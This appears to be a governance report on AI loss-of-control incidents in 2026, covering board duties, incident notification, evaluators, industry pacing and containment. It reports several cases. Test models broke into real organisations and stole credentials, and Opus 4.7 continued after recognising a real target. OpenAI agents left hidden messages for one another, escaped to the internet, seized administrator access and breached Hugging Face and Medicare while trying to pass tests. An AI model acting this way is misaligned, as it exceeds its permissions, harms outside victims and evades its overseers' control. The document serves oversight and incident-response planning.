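Directors can be personally liable if they utterly fail to set up any oversight system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. This counts as a breach of loyalty, so a clause in the company's charter that protects directors from claims of carelessness doesn't cover it. The court set a high bar, requiring "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight", and a board that tried and made a poor decision would normally not be liable.

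Claims do sometimes get past the first stage. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell sue its directors after a fatal listeria outbreak, because the alleged facts suggested that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. An AI developer's board that never asked for reports on loss of control might be in a similar position, since controlling its models is as central to its business as food safety is to Blue Bell's. Courts don't have to accept that analogy, and Mondaq notes that AI has no settled minimum of compliance that would reassure directors.

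The protocol's last row would help with both parts of the duty by bringing genuine incidents and overrides to the board and requiring it to review them. Some directors may be wary of written warnings, which could count against them later if ignored, but avoiding reports altogether moves them closer to the first kind of failure.

The duty does little to protect outsiders, because shareholders usually bring these claims on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. A business harmed by the company's AI agent would need a different legal claim. The bar for liability is also high enough that a board can avoid liability and still oversee AI poorly. A&O Shearman's *The Board's Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026) recommends that boards do more, including discussing AI regularly, using measurements for critical uses and considering whether controls match the company's appetite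 for risk. Managers then turn that appetite into working rules.

### Technical findings and executive decisions

Engineers and executives can read the same finding differently because they use it to answer different questions. If an agent opens the monitoring settings, an engineer may see an interesting anomaly with an uncertain cause, while an executive may hear that nothing was lost and conclude that nothing happened. IST found a similar gap in how participants in its exercises understood the consequences of losing control.

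A finding is easier to act on if the report explains its consequence and the decision needed. For example, a report that says "The agent used a password outside its task" could continue, "With that access, it could have switched off the monitor for all 40 agents. We have paused the agent. Please decide by noon whether the other 39 should stop too." Executives also need to see disagreement among the specialists, which a polished summary can hide. Anthropic's practice of sending internal criticism to the chief executive and then to the board is a sensible way to keep that disagreement visible.

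No published evidence shows how either remedy affects decisions. A company can run its own cheap test by giving engineers and executives the same three invented alerts and asking each person separately what they would do. If the engineers would stop the agent and the executives would not, the company has found the disagreement before a real alert occurs.

### Who pays for a stop

Stopping an AI agent can benefit the company but hurt the team that uses the agent. Suppose a stop costs a product team $20,000 and has a 5% chance of preventing a $1 million loss. The expected benefit is $50,000, so the company should stop the agent. But if the team would bear only a tenth of the loss, its own expected benefit is $5,000, which is less than the stop would cost it, so it has a financial reason to resist.

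OpenAI's stricter security caused substantial costs and delays to its research, and the new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers, as Help Net Security reports. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said people could not proceed with their workloads until the workloads met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Being blocked gives the affected teams a strong reason to help fix the problem, but also a reason to argue that the requirements are too strict. Safety researchers lost access too, and OpenAI moved their work to secure environments first.

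The most direct remedy is to charge stops to a central budget and exclude the lost time from the team's targets. In the example, the team would then lose nothing by agreeing. The central budget should also cover false alarms, or engineers will hesitate in uncertain cases, when a quick pause is most useful. A team might become careless if it never paid for anything, so repeated stops caused by the same unfixed fault could be charged to the team's own budget.

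Nobody has a good measurement of how much this helps. OpenAI showed that a leading developer can pause training for two weeks and survive, but it paused after a serious incident, when stopping was unusually easy to justify. A central budget also can't solve the same problem between competing companies.

### Protecting people who speak up

An engineer may have the formal right to stop an agent and still fear losing their job for using it. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reports that in 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about safety, which claimed that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised concerns. The letter is evidence of how the signatories saw the industry, but it doesn't establish how often retaliation happened.

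Anthropic's protections for staff who raise concerns are fairly detailed. Staff can report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, and the company promises to investigate promptly, protect them from retaliation and update the board every quarter, including on complaints it could not substantiate. Its agreements with current or former employees must not stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. Anthropic also has an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting improvements. In early 2026 it added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which could help people who are worried but not ready to accuse anyone.

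These rules remove some obvious reasons for silence, but the number of complaints would be a poor measure of whether they work. A quarter without complaints could mean that nothing went wrong or that everyone was afraid to complain. Auditors would learn more by comparing the later careers of people who complained or ordered a stop with those of similar colleagues. They would have to do this carefully in a small team, where even an anonymous complaint may reveal who made it.

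### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned of a real risk that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down later if necessary, and did not call for an immediate slowdown.

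*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reports that the website listed 1,171 signatories at one point and 1,224 by the next day. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary) reports that the signatories came from nearly a dozen firms and included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. Such support makes it hard to dismiss worry about losing control as an outsider's concern. An executive who hears it from the company's own engineers should take it seriously.

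It does not show what most employees think. An outsider's count, which thezvi quotes, compared signatures with the number of staff on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The denominators are rough, and people who didn't sign may have agreed, disagreed or never seen the letter. The signatories weren't necessarily defying their employers, since both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Even so, nearly a quarter of the signatories (267 of 1,134) were anonymous in a copy of the list made on the first day by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, though some may have wanted to avoid publicity.

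The wording was also broad enough for people with very different views to sign. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised it for playing down the danger. Thezvi thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and right, because it won more support. But the ambiguity makes the letter less useful for deciding what a company should do, since a signatory might want anything from better preparation to an early halt.

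The letter is about governments and the whole industry, so it offers little evidence of whether staff feel able to stop an agent at their own company. A company could find out by anonymously surveying everyone who works with agents. It could ask whether they know who can order a stop, whether they would currently stop an agent without permission, and what they think would happen to them if the alert proved false.

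### Companies without specialists

A small deployer may have no safety team, no lawyer and nobody on call overnight. It doesn't have time to copy a developer's committees. A&O Shearman warns against letting impractical, resource-heavy governance paralyse a business, and advises boards to focus on commercially significant and higher-risk uses.

Three people can cover the essential roles for the purchasing agent. Any employee may revoke its access. The finance manager, rather than the purchasing team, is responsible for the rating and approves a restart, because the purchasing team wants the agent running. The managing director settles disputes and keeps a short record of them. The company can pay an outside lawyer and a security firm when it needs them, and hire an auditor for a few days a year, as long as the auditor didn't sell the company the system.

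A simpler remedy for the shortage of people at night is to run the agent only when somebody is on duty. The company's worst estimate of $1.26 million assumed that the agent could place orders for 14 hours before anyone read the alert. Switching off its access at 6 p.m. removes that scenario, provided the switch-off works and staff read alerts during the day. The company would miss any bargains that appear overnight, but for most firms that would be a small loss.

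## Agreeing on a response with outside parties

An agent's mistakes can harm outside parties, and the company may need information from outside parties to fix them. Switching off the purchasing agent at night, for example, limits the company's losses but doesn't help a shop that has already shipped unwanted laptops. The company should therefore settle in advance what each outside party has to know and do. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both had serious failures in which these arrangements were missing or vague.

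### Testing partners

Developers often hire outside firms to help test models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests with one such firm, Irregular.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could reach the internet because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up and neither had noticed. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have got online. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, had led to a break-in.

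| Model | How it reached a real organisation | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. The model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the system was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used | Suspected early on that the internet might be real, then decided that it was still in a simulation |
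| An internal research model (one run) | It could not reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The false statement about the internet made matters worse by giving the models a reason to dismiss evidence that their targets were real. Mythos 5 reasoned that uploading the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then took the unfamiliar security certificates and the 2026 date on the computers' clocks as signs that the environment was staged.

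Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That describes the open connection well, but it describes Opus 4.7's behaviour less well. The model recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real system and did not stop. In two of those runs, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic finds it encouraging that the newest of the three models stopped, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

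Anthropic lists several precautions that could have prevented the break-ins or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time. Either company could have done these checks, so each could easily assume that the other had. An agreement with a testing partner should therefore name one person who tries to reach the internet from inside the test environment and signs off the result before each series of runs. It should also list the systems that are in scope, require someone to search for real companies with the same names as the fictional ones, and let either side stop a test without the other's consent.

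Anthropic moved quickly once it began its review on Thursday 23 July. It stopped all its cyber tests that day, had identified all three incidents by Friday, and notified Irregular and the three organisations on Monday. But the earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic reached first had not noticed anything. The agreement should also specify who reads the logs, how soon after each run, and how long each side keeps them.

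### Customers

Customers are easier to deal with because they already have a contract. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, an alert from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, says that two disclosures in nine days establish that the risk is no longer hypothetical, though they do not establish an industry pattern.

A deployer reading such a disclosure needs to know whether its own agents could do the same. In this case, the tests ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public models, and Anthropic says these would have blocked the behaviour. A useful contract would require the supplier to give its customers this kind of information within a few days of confirming an incident. It would also let a customer stop using the model without penalty and obtain the supplier's records of what its own agent did.

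A small company will probably have to accept a large developer's standard terms. It can still compare different developers' terms, keep its own log, and make arrangements with the businesses its agent deals with. For the purchasing agent, the company could ask its regular laptop supplier to call before shipping any order above $5,000. That would protect both businesses even if every control inside the company failed.

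### Third parties who may be harmed

A developer can't negotiate in advance with the victims of an unexpected break-in, because it doesn't know who they will be. The victims depend on the developer to tell them promptly about the break-in, which OpenAI failed to do after one of its agents broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages released on 23 November. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, it turned to Medicare's statistics portal, where it found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of the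 server's internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

| Delay | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September | 29 days |
| From the email to the agency's first look at it | About 35 hours |
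| From the email until the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials knew | 9 days |

The longest delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach, which it found only by reviewing billions of past test and training runs. A promise to notify victims quickly is therefore of limited use without monitoring to detect incidents. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests. This had let it tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

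Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports Kwon's explanation that OpenAI chose to wait the 29 days because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. He also accepted that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. While OpenAI investigated, Services Australia could not look for damage or fix the flaw, which other attackers could presumably have used too.

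OpenAI also chose a poor channel. It sent the email to an inbox for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, which the agency checked once a day. The email was about a "security vulnerability", a term also used in routine reports of flaws nobody has exploited. The agency started triaging it on a Friday afternoon and began to validate the flaw the following Monday. Kwon told the inquiry that staff had thought of the breach as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, KBC reports.

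The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes Kwon as saying that OpenAI's response was "not good enough" and that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". Sharing partial information seems right, provided the first message separates what the company knows from what it suspects. The message should say in the first line that an AI agent got into the recipient's system, then give the time, the system affected and the phone number of someone who can answer questions. The company should send it to both the security team and a senior official, so that one unread inbox does not delay it.

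The two sides also need to agree on when to go public. The released messages show that Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Both sides could settle this in the first call by setting an announcement date, which either could bring forward if other organisations were in danger.

Organisations can prepare to receive such a warning as well as to send one. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide by the time of the hearing, so receiving one is no longer a remote possibility. Even a company that has never used an AI agent needs a published security contact, someone who reads the messages at weekends, and a rule that any report of an actual break-in goes straight to a manager.

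### Reporting to the authorities

The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome this. Reporting duties already exist elsewhere, but they cover fewer incidents than a reader of the Medicare story might expect.

| Rules | What a developer has to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
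| EU code of practice | A serious incident that the model caused or may have caused | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred |

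Neither American law would clearly have covered the Medicare breach. The breach injured nobody, caused no catastrophe and involved no obvious attempt to deceive OpenAI. The EU code is a closer fit because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. If the code applied and the reporting period started on 12 August, the first report would have been due by 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI sent its email. But it is uncertain whether the code covers an internal model breaking into an Australian server, or whether this breach was serious enough to qualify.

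These reports go to public authorities, and none of the three duties requires the developer to tell an organisation that its agent has broken into the organisation's systems. A company could therefore meet every deadline in the table while the victim remained unaware. Other laws, such as those on data protection, may require notice to victims in some cases, but a company's own policy should promise it in every case.

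When a notification deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. If a 72-hour deadline starts when the company *determines* that an incident has occurred, the company can investigate for weeks first, which is how OpenAI came to delay. A company can avoid this by counting from when someone first has reason to suspect an incident. If the suspicion proves wrong, the company will have to send a correction, but that usually does less harm than leaving a victim uninformed for a month.

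Smaller developers face fewer duties. Lawfare summarises an argument by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the American laws protect smaller companies by tying their provisions to annual revenue of $500 million or more. Start-ups dispute that this frees them from the burden of complying. The exemption is also incomplete in California, where any company that has trained a frontier model must report incidents, whatever its revenue.

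A company that only uses a purchasing agent has no duty under any of these three texts. It may still have to report an incident under its contracts, its insurance policy or the rules of its industry. The people on duty need a one-page list of these contacts and deadlines, because they will not have time to read the laws during an incident.

### What competitors can agree on

Competitors have already helped one another without a formal agreement. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to find a problem that neither Anthropic nor the victims had noticed. A company that publishes how an incident happened and how it found out gives other companies something specific to look for.

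Agreeing to slow down is much harder. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed in September that AI companies give safety work time to catch up with their models' abilities. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
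2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

The first step matters because companies have little reason to trust a promise to slow down if nobody can check it. Suppose two companies would each lose $1 billion if both spent three more months on safety, but a company that did so alone would lose $5 billion as customers moved to its rival. Each might accept the $1 billion loss to make the industry safer, but neither would risk losing $5 billion on a competitor's word. Evaluators inside both companies could confirm that each was keeping to the agreement.

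Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, and Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Outlook India points out that neither reply fully endorses the plan.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, which had already reviewed several of the company's Risk Reports, was the first group to receive this access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, the design of the models or legally privileged information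 (broadly, confidential dealings with lawyers).

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. This is a clear improvement on METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve before publication. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Those at the lowest of three access levels carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

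These terms took some negotiation. According to CNA's report, from the news agency Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

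The main weakness is that companies still choose their evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine, which removes one conflict of interest. But an evaluator that wants to keep its access may hesitate to publish something damaging. Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Those supervisors answer to a regulator, however, so the bank cannot replace them.

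Six people also cannot watch everything in a company with several thousand staff. They would do best to concentrate on checks that outsiders cannot make, such as confirming that a recorded stop drill took place or that no team has quietly removed a monitoring rule. The exclusion of privileged information could become a problem after an incident, when the evaluators would most need evidence, because much of it might be off limits if the company's lawyers ran the investigation.

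### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will:

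- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways
- empower an internal team to check that these controls work
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them
- appoint an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The first commitment describes the failure at Medicare almost exactly, and the rest resemble ordinary internal and external audit, but none of the four covers warning the victims. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not create a common auditor or specify how to test the controls. Two companies could therefore both claim to comply after audits of very different quality. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which may reduce this difference. The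 Accord also says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The Accord commits each company to control its own models but does not commit anyone to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, welcomed it as a significant step that should give people more confidence in each laboratory's technology. His reasoning supports good controls inside each company, but it does not address Amodei's worry that controls may improve more slowly than the models they are supposed to contain.

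### The dispute over pacing

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". He also reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Each side therefore fears that a slowdown would favour the other.

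Amodei's plan invites both objections because it combines slowing down with measures to keep China behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and stronger protection against the theft of models. These measures partly address Trump's objection, since a country with a secure lead can give up some of it for safety, but they also give China little reason to join. The two governments have found it easier to agree on a smaller measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a second essay, published in November.

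Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his first essay, and established companies can benefit from standards that new competitors would struggle to meet. These incentives are a good reason to have outsiders check the pledges, but they don't reduce the danger. Zvi, by contrast, considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and argues that a company which races in order to set an example also makes its rivals race.

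Amodei's second essay proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also require pacing of the most advanced models and limits on speed to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still opposes a complete halt, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. Companies can adopt assessments, audits and evaluators on their own, but limits on speed depend on their rivals accepting them too.

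### Confidentiality, liability and competition law

Companies sometimes have good reasons to keep information confidential. Anthropic withholds commercially sensitive details, as well as safety information that could help malicious actors. It also held back most transcripts of its testing incidents to protect the organisations affected. But a source told Reuters that information a company regards as valuable intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks.

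The best compromise so far is to give different readers different amounts of detail. METR can examine material that the public cannot see and publish its conclusions. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript, from the run in which Mythos 5 built the malicious package. Victims need the addresses, times and commands to find out what the agent did on their systems, but they don't need to know the developer's training methods.

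Liability can discourage companies from warning victims early, because the notice may become evidence in a lawsuit. OpenAI has faced calls for legal repercussions in Australia, where the government is considering whether the Medicare breach broke the law. Kwon did not cite fear of lawsuits as a reason for the delay, but a cautious lawyer would often also advise waiting until the facts are clear. California reduces one risk of reporting by exempting incident reports from public-records requests. Lawmakers could also provide that a prompt notice is not an admission of fault, and increase the penalty for a late one. Companies that work together should settle in their contract who pays for harm to outsiders, so that they have no reason to argue about blame before warning the people affected.

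Competition law is the largest obstacle to pacing. It generally bars rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement to delay better models could look like a cartel even if the companies' only aim were safety. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Sharing the facts of an incident or a method of testing carries much less legal risk than agreeing on release dates. The companies can share this information while they wait for legislation, as long as they don't discuss prices, customers or product plans. A law that set the same limit on speed for every developer would remove most of the legal risk, because the companies would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with their rivals.

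## Planning for incidents, and what those of 2026 showed

A company can warn outsiders promptly only if its own staff notice the incident and know what to do next. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists four steps: detection, verification, response and recovery. He divides the response into containment, which stops the system from doing more harm, and threat neutralisation, which removes the danger itself. The steps closely follow a cybersecurity guide from the US standards institute NIST, which adds preparation at the start and a review at the end. Once an incident begins, that makes six stages:

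| Stage | What staff have to do | Example: the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice that something is wrong | A payment alert shows an order that nobody approved |
| Verify | Check that the event is real and how far it goes | Compare the alert with the bank's and the supplier's records |
| Contain | Stop further harm | Revoke the agent's access and ask the supplier to hold the delivery |
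| Remove the cause | Change whatever would let it happen again | Replace the account with one that cannot place orders |
| Recover | Undo the damage and resume work | Cancel the order and restart the agent with someone watching |
| Learn | Correct the plan and the risk rating | Check whether other agents have the same permission |

Staff should sometimes depart from this order. Revoking the purchasing agent's access has little downside, so they should do it as soon as they see the alert and check the bank records afterwards.

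Removing the cause is the easiest stage to skip, because the problem seems to be over once the agent is off. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment too early puts everyone back where they were before containment began. If the company cancelled the laptop order and then gave the agent the same account with the same permissions, the agent could place the same order the next time it saw a discount ending within the hour.

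RAND's 2025 report on preparedness found weaknesses at several of these stages. Somani and colleagues wrote that detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little checking by independent evaluators. They considered ordinary cybersecurity tools such as firewalls essential but said they might not be enough, and warned that containment might fail if an AI system gained significant control over resources before anyone noticed.

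They recommended that developers prepare escalation protocols, run regular exercises and have containment measures that are "rapid and flexible". A company still has to decide how rapid its containment should be, which it can work out from how much harm its agent could do per minute. Their recommendations for governments included tracking computing resources, considering mandatory incident reports and setting up channels for developers' employees to raise concerns.

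### Circuit-breakers and escalation

How best to contain an incident depends partly on whether an AI system is working against the people trying to stop it. Gruetzemacher calls an incident adversarial if an AI system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental if control fails for structural reasons. In one of his examples of an accidental incident, many agents compete for a resource such as energy or money and use it up before people can intervene.

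He recommends circuit-breakers for accidents, meaning automatic measures that people set up beforehand and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading, and nuclear plants have a similar emergency shutdown. They work because breaking the connection between the systems involved ends the harmful process. An adversary would adapt to a fixed measure, so for adversarial incidents he recommends a planned series of increasingly drastic steps. These need deliberate authorisation and stay in force until people verify that the threat is gone.

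| Severity class | Circuit-breakers for accidents | Escalating measures against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AI systems as a countermeasure |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of a national network into separate parts, emergency controls on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
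| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of power and production, even at catastrophic cost |

A company can take class 0 measures on its own systems. It can also cut off the computing power it owns or rents, but nearly everything else in classes 1 and 2 needs a government. Gruetzemacher designed the framework for catastrophes, so most companies will only use class 0.

A circuit-breaker for the purchasing agent could be a rule at the bank that blocks the account after three orders in an hour. At $1,500 an order, the company could lose at most $4,500 before the block, well below the $15,000 at the lower end of the agent's rating. The rule also works if the agent has been hijacked, because the agent cannot change the bank's settings.

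Accidents and adversaries are hard to tell apart during an incident. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got round controls and coordinated with one another, as an adversary would, but OpenAI later traced their behaviour to attempts to pass a test. Hugging Face could not have known this at the time. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible, and its chief executive said only after OpenAI came forward that he believed there had been no malicious intent. Gruetzemacher accepts that the two categories can overlap. It therefore seems safest to use the circuit-breaker first and classify the incident later. For the same reason, a person should have to reset it, even though this makes the process slower than Gruetzemacher wants.

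Gradual escalation also makes more sense for a government than for a company. Shutting down a national network would hurt millions of people, so a government has good reason to try something milder first. A company that pauses 40 agents loses some work, but if it starts with closer monitoring instead, it gives a system that may be adapting more time to do so. A company should immediately stop the agent concerned completely and, if necessary, extend the stop to every agent that uses the same model, and then to the computers they run on.

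A company will need outside help once its agent's activity has spread to computers the company does not control. OpenAI's agents had stored stolen credentials and other material in an account on another company's service, so shutting down OpenAI's machines could not remove that material. The plan should include contacts at each major supplier, the police and the national cybersecurity agency.

### What exercises can show

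The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran two tabletop exercises with elements of a loss-of-control incident. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a session its staff held on 8 April 2025 alongside a Johns Hopkins symposium on emerging technologies in Washington. They introduced participants to IST's research and then took them through crisis scenarios about AI and national security.

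Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the exercises exposed the gap in understanding that IST's working group had suspected. The exercises could not show how common that gap is, because people who attend such a symposium probably know more about technology than most policymakers. Presenting IST's research beforehand may also have affected how participants responded.

RAND, together with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila, ran three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each had 15 to 20 participants, who played members of a cabinet (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In the first round, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed FlowGPT's developer, so acting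 against the company meant admitting a mistake. The second round introduced an equally capable rival model that anyone could download and run, so the government could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company.

Without clear triggers for a national crisis, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risk. They found specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings or silence. Negotiations with other countries were, they found, too slow to help during the crisis. Their priorities for preparation included agreeing on escalation thresholds and giving governments the technical ability to assess AI risks independently.

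These findings are plausible, but some of them follow from how RAND designed the scenario. Officials worried about depending on the developer, but the scenario gave them no other trustworthy source. The exercises also had no comparison group with agreed thresholds, so they cannot show how much time thresholds would save. The scenario was about criminals misusing AI, which is a different problem from an AI system acting outside its developer's control.

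A more basic limitation of a tabletop exercise for a company is that nobody touches the real system. Staff may agree that they would stop every copy of a model within an hour, even though they don't know where all the copies are. A company should combine the discussion with a live drill. For the discussion, it could give the people on weekend duty the information OpenAI's responders had on 27 June 2026 and ask whether they would stop the test.

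### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face began in a set of cybersecurity tests called ExploitGym. OpenAI runs these tests with some safeguards switched off, to find out how much its models can do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report it published the same day give the sequence:

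| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal server that supplies software. Others find it and start leaving their own |
| 26 May | Agents use the server to reach the internet. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of the messages and the forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym test whose agents are communicating through the server. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
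| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the server. Responders find that agents have gained administrator access, take the server offline and revoke their credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents get back on to the internet and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing its source |
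| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity on its internal systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacts the company and connects the two investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |

OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

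Accounts of the other victims differ. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents hacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI's later report describes agents using publicly exposed credentials to get into accounts on outside services, but attacking only one service besides Hugging Face. In that case they broke into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal, and Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

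Some reported details changed as the investigations went on. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that silently changing a public account would be a failure, but that revising it is not a failure in itself. A company should publish early, though it will probably get some details wrong. It should date each correction so that victims can see what has changed.

### Why the agents did it

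OpenAI identified four patterns in the agents' behaviour: looking for ways to cheat, persisting when a task seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation and adopting one another's goals.

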